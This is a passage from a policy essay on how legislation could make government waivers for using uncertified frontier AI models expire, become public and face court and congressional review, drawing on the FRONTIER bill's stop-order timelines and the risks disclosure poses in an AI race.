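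The law can also make each waiver expire. Drafters could use the deadlines for stop orders in the July U.S. House of Representatives bill as a template. A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgement, while a final one needs a full written finding. The table is based on everyone taking the maximum time and the developer suing on the day of the final order.

| Day | What happens to a stop order |
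|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary issues a provisional order |
| 3 | Congress receives a copy |
| 10 | The developer's time to request a hearing ends |
| 40 | The secretary decides after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order ends, or a final order replaces it |
| 55 | A court sets a timetable for the developer's lawsuit |
| 135 | The final order ends unless the secretary renews it |

When a stop order expires, the developer can use the model again. If a waiver expired on the same schedule, the ministry would have to stop using the model unless it had obtained a certificate or a renewal. Officials who wanted to keep using it would have to keep making their case.

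The bill also guards against some of the tricks presidents have used with the War Powers deadline. The secretary cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. An order normally extends to later models trained largely on the original model's weights or outputs. In a waiver law, similar wording would stop a ministry from changing a model slightly and claiming another 45 days.

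But a rival's latest advance could always count as a materially different fact. After four months the armed forces may also depend on the model, and ministers may think that switching it off is more dangerous than renewing the waiver. The law could reduce that problem by requiring the ministry to keep a certified older model ready as a replacement. If the model's weights have been published, the waiver's expiry won't stop people from using them.

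### Writing a costly, public waiver

In Lohmann's model, the best penalty stops ordinary waivers but not the gravest ones. A drafter cannot set the political penalty directly, but can decide who has to act, what they must disclose and who can respond.

The minister should personally sign a finding that names the model, the permitted use and the tests that the ministry wants to skip. The finding should explain why shortening those tests would not be enough, and the laboratory's opinion should accompany it in the laboratory's own words. The clean-air exemptions had almost identical one-page justifications, and requiring details about each model would make it harder to reuse the same text.

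The FRONTIER bill is a useful but incomplete guide to writing publication requirements. The secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. The secretary could remove passages for national security reasons, but the published version would have to describe the kind of material removed and give a reason. The bill doesn't require publication of provisional orders, so the public might not learn of one for 45 days unless the developer announced it.

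The bill would send every order to the commerce and judiciary committees in Congress within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. A military waiver should also go to the intelligence and armed services committees, which regularly handle secret evidence and include members of the opposition. The law should list the facts that must eventually become public: that a waiver exists, who signed it, when it ends and whether the laboratory objected.

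Fast court review is harder to arrange for a waiver than for a stop order. The FRONTIER bill sends lawsuits to one federal court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. But a developer whose model goes to the army early is unlikely to sue. Congress cannot let just anyone sue, because federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own. A competitor that lost a military contract while it waited for a certificate would probably meet that requirement.

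Judges can read classified evidence in private, and a lawyer with a security clearance can argue against the ministry. Judges will probably still hesitate to decide whether a rival is three weeks away. They can more confidently check whether the minister made the required finding and whether the ministry kept to the permitted use. When a lead lasts only weeks, the ruling will often come too late to stop the first waiver, but it could still prevent a renewal.

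A vote in the legislature is the most direct check, and its strength depends on what happens if the vote fails. If a waiver stands unless Congress blocks it, the president can veto the attempt, so opponents need 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators if everyone votes. If the waiver instead lapses on day 21 unless both chambers approve it, a majority in either chamber can end it. The law should guarantee the vote by a fixed date and exempt it from the filibuster, a Senate practice that would let 41 senators block a waiver most members supported.

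This procedure suits a sudden crisis because the ministry could use the model until the vote. Legislators could discuss the intelligence in a closed session and publish each member's vote. Drafters could also require a larger majority for each successive renewal, as Ackerman proposes, though a high threshold might again push a determined government towards secrecy.

### What a public waiver tells a rival

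A published waiver reveals that a state has a model it wants to use before testing is finished. The date may show how far the programme has got, and the list of skipped tests may show what the model is for. A rival state could respond by skipping its own tests, trying harder to steal the model or preparing defences against the model.

This is a strong objection to publishing test results. If the laboratory refuses a certificate because a model gives usable help with attacks on power grids, announcing the reason reveals that ability. Such results belong in the classified annex. The objection is weaker against publishing a notice that a waiver exists, especially if the developer has already announced the model or the rival's spies have found out about it.

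The government could also publish on a fixed schedule. A report on 15 April might give the number of waivers signed from January to March, even if it was zero. If the ministry signed a waiver on 5 March, the public would learn of it 41 days later, and the rival could not tell from the report exactly when it was signed. But if an untested model did serious harm within those 41 days, the public would learn of the waiver too late to object to it. The relevant committees would still have to receive the finding within three days.

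Publication might sometimes help the state. A government that reports no waivers quarter after quarter gives its rival some reason to think the gate is working. In several models of the AI race, a state is more willing to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. But the rival would still suspect secret breaches, so the reports would reassure it much more if outsiders could check them. A report of several waivers could persuade the rival to abandon its own tests.

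The risk to security therefore justifies removing details and delaying the public notice by some weeks, but it seldom justifies permanent secrecy. A model that is valuable only as a surprise is a harder case, because even a late and heavily edited notice might reveal too much. Only a few legislators would then know about the waiver. They would hear the same alarming intelligence as the minister, and if they objected, they could not tell voters why.
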